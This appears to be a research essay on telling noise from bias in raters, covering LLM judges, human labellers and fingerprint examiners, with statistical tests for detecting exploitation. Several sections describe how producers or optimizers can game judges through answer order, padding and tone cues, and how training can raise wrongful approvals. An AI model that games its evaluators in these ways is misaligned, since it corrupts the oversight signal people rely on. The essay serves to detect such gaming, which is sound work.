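| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.3% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 |

Qwen 3 8B and Minimax M2.7 changed their verdicts about equally often when the answers swapped places, but for different reasons. Minimax changed 18% of its verdicts after the swap, but it also changed 11% on an identical repeat, so much of the 18% was probably noise. Its changes favoured each position about equally. Qwen almost never changed a verdict on an identical repeat, so nearly all its changes after the swap were due to the new order, and they mostly favoured one position.

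Among 15 of the 17 judges, repeatability did not predict position bias (the correlation is 0.05). Across all 17, the correlation is about 0.5, with more repeatable judges tending to be more biased. The other two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, account for almost all of that correlation.

The position-bias figures are safer for ranking judges than for calculating how often the first answer wins. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, so only verdicts that change when the order is swapped can create a bias. The printed formula limits the bias to half the share of verdicts that change, but Qwen's 0.192 is slightly more than the whole share. Ties or a different scaling may explain this.

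Several newer judges had almost no position bias. Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all released in early 2026, scored 0.015 or less. But GPT-5.4, from the same period, scored 0.083, and two Gemini models released a month apart in 2025 scored 0.002 and 0.125. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to make the judges comparable, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

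The order of the answers mattered more when the judges found the comparison hard. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with an objectively correct answer, the average share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from 10% to 17%. For Qwen 3 8B it rose to 37%, although only 2% of its verdicts changed when it repeated an identical comparison. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most accurate judges on this set, changed only 2% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

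A judge with one bias may not have others. The correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including Qwen 3 8B. This doesn't show that padding an answer would fail to sway a judge, because the researchers compared existing answers and did not lengthen any. Position bias is hard for an answer's producer to exploit, since the person running the comparison normally decides which answer comes first.

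### What a majority vote changes

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority for that question. Two GPT-4o-mini runs on the same question therefore disagreed about 18% of the time, ignoring ties. Most of the inconsistency came from a minority of questions. For the median question, only 4% to 6% of verdicts differed from the majority.

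Averaged over all the questions, a single run matched the majority of the 50 runs 87% of the time. A majority vote needed about three runs to match it 90% of the time and 11 runs to reach 95%. For the 15 questions on which the judges were least consistent, a majority vote needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

A majority vote removes chance departures from the verdict that the judge tends to give, but it has no influence on which verdict that is. If the runs are independent and there are no ties, the vote has these effects:

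| Chance that one run picks a given answer | Majority of 3 runs | Majority of 11 runs | Majority of 51 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |
| 75% | 84% | 97% | over 99% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

A majority vote over repeated runs can turn a judge's slight lean into a near-certain verdict, which helps if the judge leans towards the better answer. But if the judge picks the worse answer 60% of the time because that answer comes first, a majority vote of 51 runs would pick it 93% of the time. Averaging numerical scores leaves a bias the same size.

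To remove position bias, researchers have to swap the order of the answers as well as repeat the question. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge picks whichever comes first 70% of the time. Fifty runs in one order would give the first answer about 35 votes and the second about 15, but 25 runs in each order would give each answer about 25. Swapping doesn't help with a bias towards something in the answer itself, such as a confident tone, because the tone moves with the answer.

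Yagubyan also reports a first-position preference in GPT-4o-mini, whose majority verdict favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions (72%). A judge with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini favoured A on 17, which could easily be chance.

The evidence that position caused this is weak. Answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from the larger GPT-4o, so the judge may have preferred its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Yagubyan also reports that the order was random in each run. If it was, and if A refers to an answer rather than a position, the 72% doesn't measure position bias.

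### Repeats under fixed settings

Developers often try to make a judge reproducible by fixing the model version and setting the sampling temperature to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested how well this works by running four judges ten times each on the same comparisons. The share of comparisons on which two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Arena-Hard benchmark to 9.71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

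Gemini 2.5 Pro was in between, at 4.9% on Arena-Hard. It gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons. On the rest, two randomly chosen runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. This noise mostly averaged out over the whole benchmark. None of the ten models compared with a fixed baseline switched between an overall win and an overall loss across the ten runs.

A model's repeatability also depends on how researchers test it. Like Ayyagari, Norman and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of zero, but it changed 6.5% of its verdicts on identical repeats, about 50 times the rate Ayyagari found on Arena-Hard. The two studies used different items and instructions, and only Norman and colleagues prevented the system from reusing stored responses. Any reuse would have made the judge look more consistent in Ayyagari's study.

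In a pilot test with 80 prompts, Ayyagari had two judges compare answers from two Gemini models, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, ten times in each order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same flip rate in both orders, 2.86% and 2.89%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 6.2% and 7.6%. Both judges picked the same overall winner every time, whichever model's answers came first.

These results show that the judges contradicted themselves even when the order stayed the same, so position bias can't explain the noise. They are weaker evidence that the judges had no position bias. If one model won 75% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 65% when they came second, it would win overall in both orders, even though its win rate shifted by ten percentage points. Ayyagari notes that the quality gap between these two models could hide a position effect that would appear in near-ties. In the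 full experiment, the baseline's answer always came first, so a position preference would have shifted every model's win rate.

The full experiment also contains a disagreement that more runs could not settle. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked its own Arena-Hard answers above those of a Qwen model in all ten runs, while the three Claude judges put the Qwen model ahead in all ten of theirs. Gemini may favour its own answers. A length limit had also cut off some answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated these.

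### Why temperature changes noise but not bias

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the temperature T controls how closely its choice follows the scores. Suppose the next token is the verdict, "approve" or "reject", and s is the score for "approve" minus the score for "reject". Then

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

A high temperature moves this probability towards 50%. As T approaches zero, the judge always gives the verdict with the higher score. Suppose s is −0.5 for a plain answer and padding adds one point, making it +0.5:

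| Temperature | Approves the plain answer | Approves the padded answer | Identical repeats that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 49% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 39% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Padding adds one point to the score at every temperature. Lowering the temperature removes the inconsistency, but for this answer it also makes padding affect the verdict much more. If the plain answer had scored +0.5, a judge at a temperature near zero would have approved both versions, and padding would have seemed to have no effect. At low temperatures, a bias therefore shows only in answers close enough to the borderline for it to change the verdict.

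The formula is exact only when the judge writes its verdict first. If the judge writes its reasoning before the verdict, the temperature also affects the reasoning, which could change the verdict in less predictable ways.

Yagubyan ran the main experiment at a temperature of 1 and then repeated it at zero. The share of verdicts outside the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still split evenly on one question. The repeat did not measure position bias, but Qwen 3 8B's strong position bias appeared at a temperature of zero, so that setting doesn't prevent position bias.

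Ayyagari suggests three reasons why verdicts still vary at temperature zero, but tests none of them. Rounding errors can depend on how the provider groups requests for processing. In some models, other users' requests can affect which parts of the model handle a given request. The provider may also run requests on different types of hardware. Such small disturbances would change a verdict only when the two scores were almost equal, which fits the finding that most comparisons never changed.

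### Cues that make a judge more consistent

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that a biasing cue can make a judge's verdicts more repeatable. They gave judges pairs of answers to programming problems, one correct and one incorrect, at a temperature of 0.6. In some conditions they added a note that made the two answers sound different, without changing the answers themselves. One note described the first assistant's tone as confident and constructive and the second's as hesitant and somewhat negative.

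The effect was strongest for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code. The table averages over trials with the correct answer first and trials with it second:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the first answer, no note | 58% | 59% | 62% |
| Chose the first answer, tone note | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Same verdict twice, no note | 59% | 66% | 50% |
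| Same verdict twice, tone note | 86% | 87% | 81% |
| Correct, no note | 53% | 58% | 50% |
| Correct, tone note | 51% | 53% | 50% |

The note made the judge far more consistent on all three tasks but no more accurate on any of them. On the code-writing task, when the correct answer came second, the judge chose it only 8% of the time, compared with 44% without the note. A judge that ignored the code and randomly picked the first answer 92% of the time would agree with itself on 85% of repeats (0.92² + 0.08²), almost exactly the rate observed for this judge.

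Three other notes also raised consistency by at least seven percentage points on every task. They described the first answer as a refined version, as following an expert handbook, or as including detailed reasoning. A note that called the first answer long and detailed instead made the judge less likely to choose it. The judge chose that answer only 29% of the time when judging code, so a producer would have to learn which way each cue works.

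Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, was more consistent to begin with. The notes barely affected its consistency when it judged written or repaired code. When it judged tests, a note about rich formatting and trivia raised its self-agreement from 71% to 80% and made it less likely to choose the first answer. But it gave a usable verdict on only about 41% of the test-writing pairs.

Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for a third judge, which they call GPT, with self-agreement on tests rising from 70% to 82% under the formatting note. These figures need checking because, in all 33 combinations of note and task, the published change in GPT's overall accuracy with the correct answer first matches Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places. Two separately tested models would almost never match this closely, so the GPT results shouldn't count as independent evidence.

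Results from both Qwen judges suggest that a cue raises consistency most when the judge has little other basis for its verdicts. Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B did little better than chance at telling correct code from incorrect code, and its verdicts varied widely as a result. The tone note gave it a simple cue to follow. A developer who picks the instructions that produce the most repeatable verdicts could therefore choose the ones containing the biasing note.

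### What carries over to people

People can also be consistent and biased, like Carla, the imaginary rater who never contradicted herself but rewarded padding. The arithmetic of majority votes also applies to people, provided their verdicts are independent.

People who judge the same item repeatedly usually remember it, tire or change their minds, so the finding that 11 runs were enough on average doesn't show how many times to ask a person. It may not apply to other models either, since it comes from two language-model judges and 29 questions with closely matched answers. Models don't tire, but their verdicts can still drift, because a provider may update a model without telling its users.

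Human raters have no equivalent of a temperature setting. Clearer instructions or fewer categories may make their verdicts more consistent, but these changes also alter the question raters are answering, so they may change the raters' biases too.

Averaging 50 runs of one model reduces only the occasion noise, because the runs are more like repeated judgments by one forgetful person than judgments by 50 different people. Averaging across several models should also average out lasting preferences, but only those the models don't share. Yagubyan's two judges reached different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions, although both came from the same company.

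## What pattern of inconsistency would show that a rater is being exploited?

A developer who measures how often a rater changes her verdicts might want a limit above which something must be wrong. No such limit exists, because exploitation can raise the flip rate, lower it or leave it where it was. A rater who approves an item with probability p changes her verdict on 2p(1 − p) of identical repeats. Suppose a producer starts with an answer that she approves 30% of the time and gradually learns what she likes:

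| Chance of approval | Verdicts that change on an identical repeat |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0% |

The rater is exactly as inconsistent when she approves 70% of the time as she was at 30%, and an exploit that always works leaves no inconsistency at all. An auditor who looked only for erratic raters would stop worrying about her just when the producer could always get her approval.

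Too little variation can be a warning. Laboratory technicians who counted blood cells by eye learned in training that correct counts fall within a certain range. For years they reported counts that varied less than real counts could, and researchers discovered this only when they used a more accurate photographic method.

### Comparing two versions of an item

To detect an influence on the rater, researchers have to compare two versions of an item. Suppose she approves one version with probability a and the other with probability b, and each verdict is independent of the rest. If she judges each version twice, her average flip rate on these identical repeats is

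½ × 2a(1 − a) + ½ × 2b(1 − b) = a + b − a² − b²

If she instead judges each version once, her two verdicts differ when she approves only the first version or only the second:

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

Subtracting the first result from the second gives the extra flips that the change of version causes:

a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)²

The two kinds of flip also differ in how often they occur. The share of pairs in which she approves only the first version, minus the share in which she approves only the second, is

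a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

The pattern is a net shift in verdicts toward one version of an answer. If a rater approves a padded answer 85% of the time and the plain version 75% of the time, she changes her verdict on 25.5% of identical padded repeats and 37.5% of identical plain ones, an average of 31.5%. Her verdicts differ between the two versions only slightly more often, in 32.5% of pairs. But she approves only the padded answer in 21.25% of pairs and only the plain one in 11.25%, a net shift of 10 percentage points toward the padded answer.

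Because the net shift is so much larger than the rise in the flip rate, it is far easier to detect. The table shows roughly how many pairs of verdicts a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none:

| Approval of the two versions | Net shift | Pairs needed to detect the net shift | Pairs needed in each group to detect the extra flips |
|---|---|---|---|
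| 90% and 70% | 20 points | 65 | 2,100 |
| 85% and 75% | 10 points | 250 | 34,000 |
| 82.5% and 77.5% | 5 points | 1,000 | 550,000 |

The last column has two groups because it compares pairs of different versions against identical repeats. Halving the shift multiplies the number of pairs by about four in the third column and by about 16 in the fourth.

Extra flips can show that padding affects verdicts even when the net shift is zero. Over many items, the average of (a − b)² equals the square of the average shift plus the variance of the shifts. If padding raises approval by 20 percentage points for half the answers and lowers it by 20 for the other half, the net shift is zero, but the flip rate rises by four points. A producer who pads every answer gains nothing overall, but one who learns which answers benefit can pad only those and gain 20 points on each.

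### Testing the net shift

McNemar's test shows whether a net shift could be due to chance. It uses only the pairs in which the rater's two verdicts differ, because the others contain no information about direction. Let u be the number of pairs in which she approves only the padded version and d the number in which she approves only the plain one. If padding has no effect, each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

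(u − d)² / (u + d)

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 about 5% of the time. With 250 pairs and the approval rates above, the expected counts are about 53 and 28. The statistic is then 25²/81, or 7.7, which chance would exceed only about 0.5% of the time. When there are few changed verdicts, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

The same test detects drift when applied to identical repeats. The fingerprint examiners made 47 changes to exclusion and 44 away from it, which gives a statistic of 0.1. The pathologists made 107 changes to negative and 73 to positive, which gives 6.4. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a statistic larger than that would occur about 1% of the time.

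McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, and that assumption fails when one rater supplies many of them. Suppose five raters judge 50 pairs each, and the effect of padding varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points. Treating the 250 pairs as independent gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. Differences between raters contribute a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, and the two combine to give about 5.7. An observed shift of 10 points is then less than two standard errors from zero, which is not enough to establish the effect for raters in general.

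Repeated items raise the same difficulty. If a rater judges ten answers 25 times each in both versions, the result may be very precise for those ten answers and say little about others. The remedy is a model of the log-odds of approval that allows for both:

log-odds of approval = item + rater + padded × (b + item's own response + rater's own response)

This model extends the earlier fixed-effect model by letting the effect of padding vary from item to item, and b is still the average effect. If the study has only one rater, her terms become part of that average, and the conclusion applies only to her.

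### The same direction in different raters

A net shift shows that a feature changes verdicts, but a rater can have this weakness without anyone exploiting it. Proving exploitation also requires linking the shift to an optimizer and showing that the resulting verdicts are wrong.

When different raters' verdicts shift the same way, that suggests a cause beyond individual taste. If padding did nothing, at least nine of ten raters would lean in the same direction only about 2% of the time. A rater may still be exploited when the others don't shift, because a producer who knows who will judge the item can target a weakness that no other rater has.

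Raters also shift their verdicts in the same direction when a change gives them a good reason to. If the added sentences in a padded answer include a source for a disputed figure, higher approval may be justified. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test of relevance for forensic examiners, who judge whether two patterns, such as fingerprints, have the same source. Background information is relevant if it changes p(E | H) or p(E | A), the probability of observing the patterns E if they have the same source (H) or different sources (A). Knowing that a print came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve can distort the print. A suspect's confession is irrelevant, because it doesn't change how similar two prints from the same finger, or from different fingers, would look.

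Information that is irrelevant in this sense can still make an examiner right more often, since suspects who confess are more likely to be guilty. Some commentators defend using it for that reason. Others object that the jury also hears about the confession and so counts it twice, believing that the fingerprint verdict is separate evidence. Whether the confession's influence is a bias therefore depends on whether the examiner's job is to judge the prints or the case, and researchers have to decide which before they look at the verdicts. To test the effect of padding, they can add text that contains no new information.

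Shared working conditions can also shift many raters' verdicts at once. If strain were shifting preference labels, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would expect verdicts to drift during a session and over months, and several raters to change at the same time when their work changes. They would doubt this explanation if the drift disappeared after accounting for prompt topics, model version and changes to the raters' instructions. All of these patterns can occur without any producer trying to influence the raters. Randomly assigning the two versions being compared within the same session rules out such causes, because strain or a new instruction then affects both versions alike.

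### Growth with optimization

If an optimizer is exploiting a rater, the gap between her verdicts and the correct ones should widen as optimization continues. To test this, researchers can save answers from several stages of training, shuffle them and have the same raters judge them without knowing which stage each came from.

Mixing the stages matters because raters learn and their standards drift. If they judge the early answers in January and the late ones in June, a rise in approval could be due to six months of experience. Language-model judges can change too, and Norman and colleagues describe their measurements as a five-week snapshot. A judge should therefore score the old answers again alongside the new ones.

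Luck can also widen the gap between score and quality as the number of answers to choose from grows. In the earlier example of choosing the best-rated of 16 answers, luck contributed 12.5 points to the winner's lead. With the same noise, luck contributes about 7 points among 4 answers and 17 among 64, so the gap more than doubles even though the rater has no bias. A second set of verdicts on the winners removes this gap.

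The remaining alternative is that the answers have really improved, in which case approval and accuracy should rise together. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a language model argued for an answer that was correct only half the time, and a judge decided whether to accept it. Judges agreed more often with stronger models and became less accurate as a result. Better answers can't explain the rise in agreement, because the researchers fixed how often the models argued for the truth.

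### Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections

When researchers know which answers are correct, they can separate different causes by looking at correct and incorrect answers separately. Suppose a rater starts by approving 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones:

| What changes | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% |
| Her verdicts become noisier | 70% | 30% |
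| Producers explain their answers better | 90% | 10% |
| She becomes more lenient | 90% | 35% |
| Producers make incorrect answers more convincing | 80% | 45% |

Noise makes a rater approve more incorrect answers and reject more correct ones. Sound explanations make both errors rarer, because they help her recognise correct answers and see the faults in incorrect ones. Exploitation raises wrongful approvals without raising wrongful rejections, the pattern Wen and colleagues reported after training in their disputed experiment. Leniency can produce the same pattern, so researchers can check for it by mixing some answers from before training in with the new ones. A rater who has become more lenient will approve more of the old answers too, while one who is facing more convincing errors will judge the old answers as before.

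Leniency can do more damage than you would expect from the approval rate. Thompson models fingerprint comparison as a judgment of similarity with a threshold for declaring a match. He fitted the model to an earlier test of examiners, in which a declared match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation cuts this ratio to about 250, and lowering it by a whole standard deviation cuts it to about 39. Most same-finger pairs already exceed the threshold, so lowering it can add few correct matches, but false matches start out very rare and multiply quickly. If a producer's feature works by lowering the rater's threshold, it helps both correct and incorrect answers, but the producer of incorrect ones gains proportionally more.

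A rater may also accept wrong answers because she has good reason to trust their source. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and told them that the model was usually but not always correct. Someone who couldn't judge the answers would do well to defer to it. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

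Nobody had trained that model to win these participants over, so their misplaced confidence is not evidence of exploitation. But a producer with a good reputation could exploit it. Researchers can measure the effect of reputation by attributing the same answers to a trusted source for some raters and to an unknown one for others.

### Do the verdicts survive a second reading?

An item that won approval through a chance error should do worse when judged afresh, because the same error is unlikely to recur. An item that exploits a bias should keep most of its advantage. Good items also keep their advantage, so keeping it is evidence of exploitation only when the item should have been rejected.

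In the fingerprint retest, examiners repeated about three in ten of their wrong exclusions, but none of the four wrong matches that Ulery and colleagues could retest. Four retests are too few to show that wrong exclusions are more persistent than wrong matches. If wrong matches also recurred 30% of the time, none of four would recur in 24% of such tests.

Giving the item to a different rater is a stricter test, because it also removes the first rater's lasting quirks. In the original fingerprint test, no two examiners made a wrong match on the same pair of prints. Wrong exclusions were far more widespread, with 85% of examiners making at least one and half of all same-finger pairs wrongly excluded by at least one examiner. A producer who wanted a wrong exclusion would have had many prints to choose from. The researchers had designed the test to minimise outside influence, so errors can be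 common and concentrated on particular items even when nobody is exploiting the raters.

A second verdict from a language-model judge may add no new information. A judge that almost never changes its verdict will repeat an error whether the cause is a bias or an accident of wording, and a system that stores responses may return the old one. Asking a different model, or rewording the answer without changing its meaning, is more informative than running the same judge again on the same text.

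Fresh data are also the best protection against false alarms from testing many features. If none of 20 features affects a rater and a researcher tests each with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will appear to have an effect 64% of the time. Researchers can name the feature before they see the verdicts, require stronger evidence (a 0.25% false-alarm rate per test instead of 5% for 20 tests) or confirm the result on new items. The same problem affects an optimizer that tries thousands of variations, so many of the tricks it seems to find will fail on the next rater.

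### Fingerprint examiners and case information

Some experiments on fingerprint examiners come close to comparing two versions. They keep the prints the same and change only the accompanying information.

The FBI once matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an innocent man. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this well-known mistake to test five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each examiner, the researchers found an archived pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. A colleague then presented the pair during normal work and said it was the FBI's mistaken match. The examiners had agreed months before to be tested at an unannounced time, and they were told to ignore the background and judge only the prints.

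One examiner declared a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed that all five pairs matched.

The experiment did not repeat the comparisons without the misleading story, so the baseline rate of changed verdicts has to come from another study. In the retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners changed about 11% of their matches. At that rate, at least four of five examiners would change their verdicts in about one in 1,500 such experiments. But examiners changed 31% of the matches they had rated difficult, which would raise the chance to about one in 29. The two verdicts were also five years apart here, compared with seven months in the retest. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence than their number. Examiners who change their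 minds in ordinary conditions mostly move to or from "no conclusion", whereas three of the five here reversed a firm conclusion.

Dror and colleagues argue that their small sample doesn't undermine the finding. They say that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the others had changed their verdicts, about 10% would still have proved susceptible. But examiners change about that share of their matches without any misleading story, so that result would not have been evidence of bias.

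Dror and Charlton added the missing control in a second experiment, published the same year. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, four of which they had called matches and four exclusions. Four pairs came with no case information. The other four came with a routine detail that contradicted the earlier verdict, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

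| Information | Verdicts | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 2 (8%) |
| Contradicted the earlier verdict | 24 | 4 (17%) |

If the information had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about two-thirds of the time. One examiner made three of the six changes. Detecting a real difference between 8% and 17% would take about 240 verdicts in each group, ten times as many as the experiment had.

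The direction of the changes doesn't help here. The information always contradicted the examiners' earlier verdict, so any change in that group would have been towards what the information suggested. If the researchers had assigned "confessed" and "in custody" at random, regardless of the earlier verdict, they could have compared how often examiners declared a match under each and calculated a net shift.

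Later writers often cite the experiment without this context. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, for example, presents the 17% as an early demonstration that irrelevant information changes examiners' judgments. The relevant figure is the difference between that 17% and the 8% without such information. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, did treat reliability and bias separately. They put the examiners' reliability at 89% and concluded that the examiners were also open to bias. Their study also had six examiners and used archived verdicts, so it is probably a reanalysis of the same data rather than a replication.

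Other experiments compared groups of people who received different information:

| Study | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langenburg and colleagues | Whether 43 experts saw another examiner's conclusions, and how eminent that examiner was | Experts became more reluctant to declare a match |
| Fraser-MacKenzie and colleagues | Whether examiners saw a crime-scene print alone or beside another print | A non-matching print made them more inclined to call the first one suitable for comparison |
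| Pena and colleagues | How much case information experts and students received | No effect of withholding it |

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, also tested 86 medical students and found a stronger effect on them than on the experts. The experts shifted towards caution, so giving them an eminent colleague's opinion to get a match might have had the opposite effect. Fraser-MacKenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013), in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found an influence that the person choosing the comparison print could control. The null result in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) is evidence against a large effect of ordinary case information, but it can't rule out one too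 small for the study to detect.

Eleven experiments across the forensic sciences gave practitioners or trainees information about a suspect or crime, and nine found that it influenced their conclusions. This count suggests that the effect is real, although researchers are more likely to publish positive results, and it doesn't measure the effect's size. OSAC, an American body that develops forensic standards, still calls for more research on how such information affects fingerprint examiners in its statement *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025).

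The evidence therefore shows ordinary inconsistency among examiners, and strong misleading information probably also shifts their verdicts in a particular direction. For routine information, both the size and the direction of the shift remain uncertain. None of these experiments tested exploitation, because nobody adjusted the information in response to the examiners' verdicts. A detective who noticed which details were followed by matches, and began to include them with every print, would be exploiting the examiners.

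### A decision procedure

Before collecting verdicts, researchers should name the feature they suspect, assign the versions at random, include identical repeats and decide how large a shift would matter. That threshold depends on who could use the shift. Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone using a language-model judge with self-agreement above 95% check that its position bias is below 0.10. A judge just under that limit can still pick the first answer almost 60% of the time, so moving an answer from second to first could raise its average chance of winning by nearly 20 percentage points. This may be harmless if the order is random, but not if a producer chooses it. Training labels need an even stricter limit, because strong optimization can make a feature almost universal even when raters prefer it only slightly.

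Suppose the researchers decide that a shift of five points would matter. With about 1,400 independent pairs and an approval rate near 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the net shift extends about three points either side of the estimate. They can then proceed as follows:

1. If the interval includes both zero and shifts of five points or more, conclude nothing and collect more verdicts. A result that is not statistically significant does not show that the rater is merely noisy.
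2. If the whole interval lies within five points of zero and verdicts still change on identical repeats, attribute those changes to noise as far as this feature is concerned, once the repeats have been checked for drift. A clear excess of flips between versions would mean that the feature matters in opposite directions for different items or raters.
3. If the interval excludes zero, conclude that there is a directional shift. If the researchers chose the feature after seeing the verdicts, they should first confirm the shift on new items. A shift smaller than five points is still a shift, even if it is too small to matter for the purpose at hand.
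4. If the shift also moves verdicts away from an independent standard, and producers control the feature, call it an exploitable bias. Without such a standard, the conclusion stays at a directional shift.
5. Conclude that someone or something is exploiting the rater only if producers use the feature more because of her verdicts, and fresh verdicts confirm that it wins approval for items that should fail.

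The fifth step needs a comparison between optimizers, since a feature can spread in training for reasons unrelated to the rater's preferences. Researchers could train two identical copies of a model, one on the rater's verdicts on unedited answers and the other on her verdicts on answers with the padding removed. If only the first copy learned to pad, and raters who had no part in the training approved more of its incorrect answers with the padding than without it, the original rater's bias would be the best explanation.
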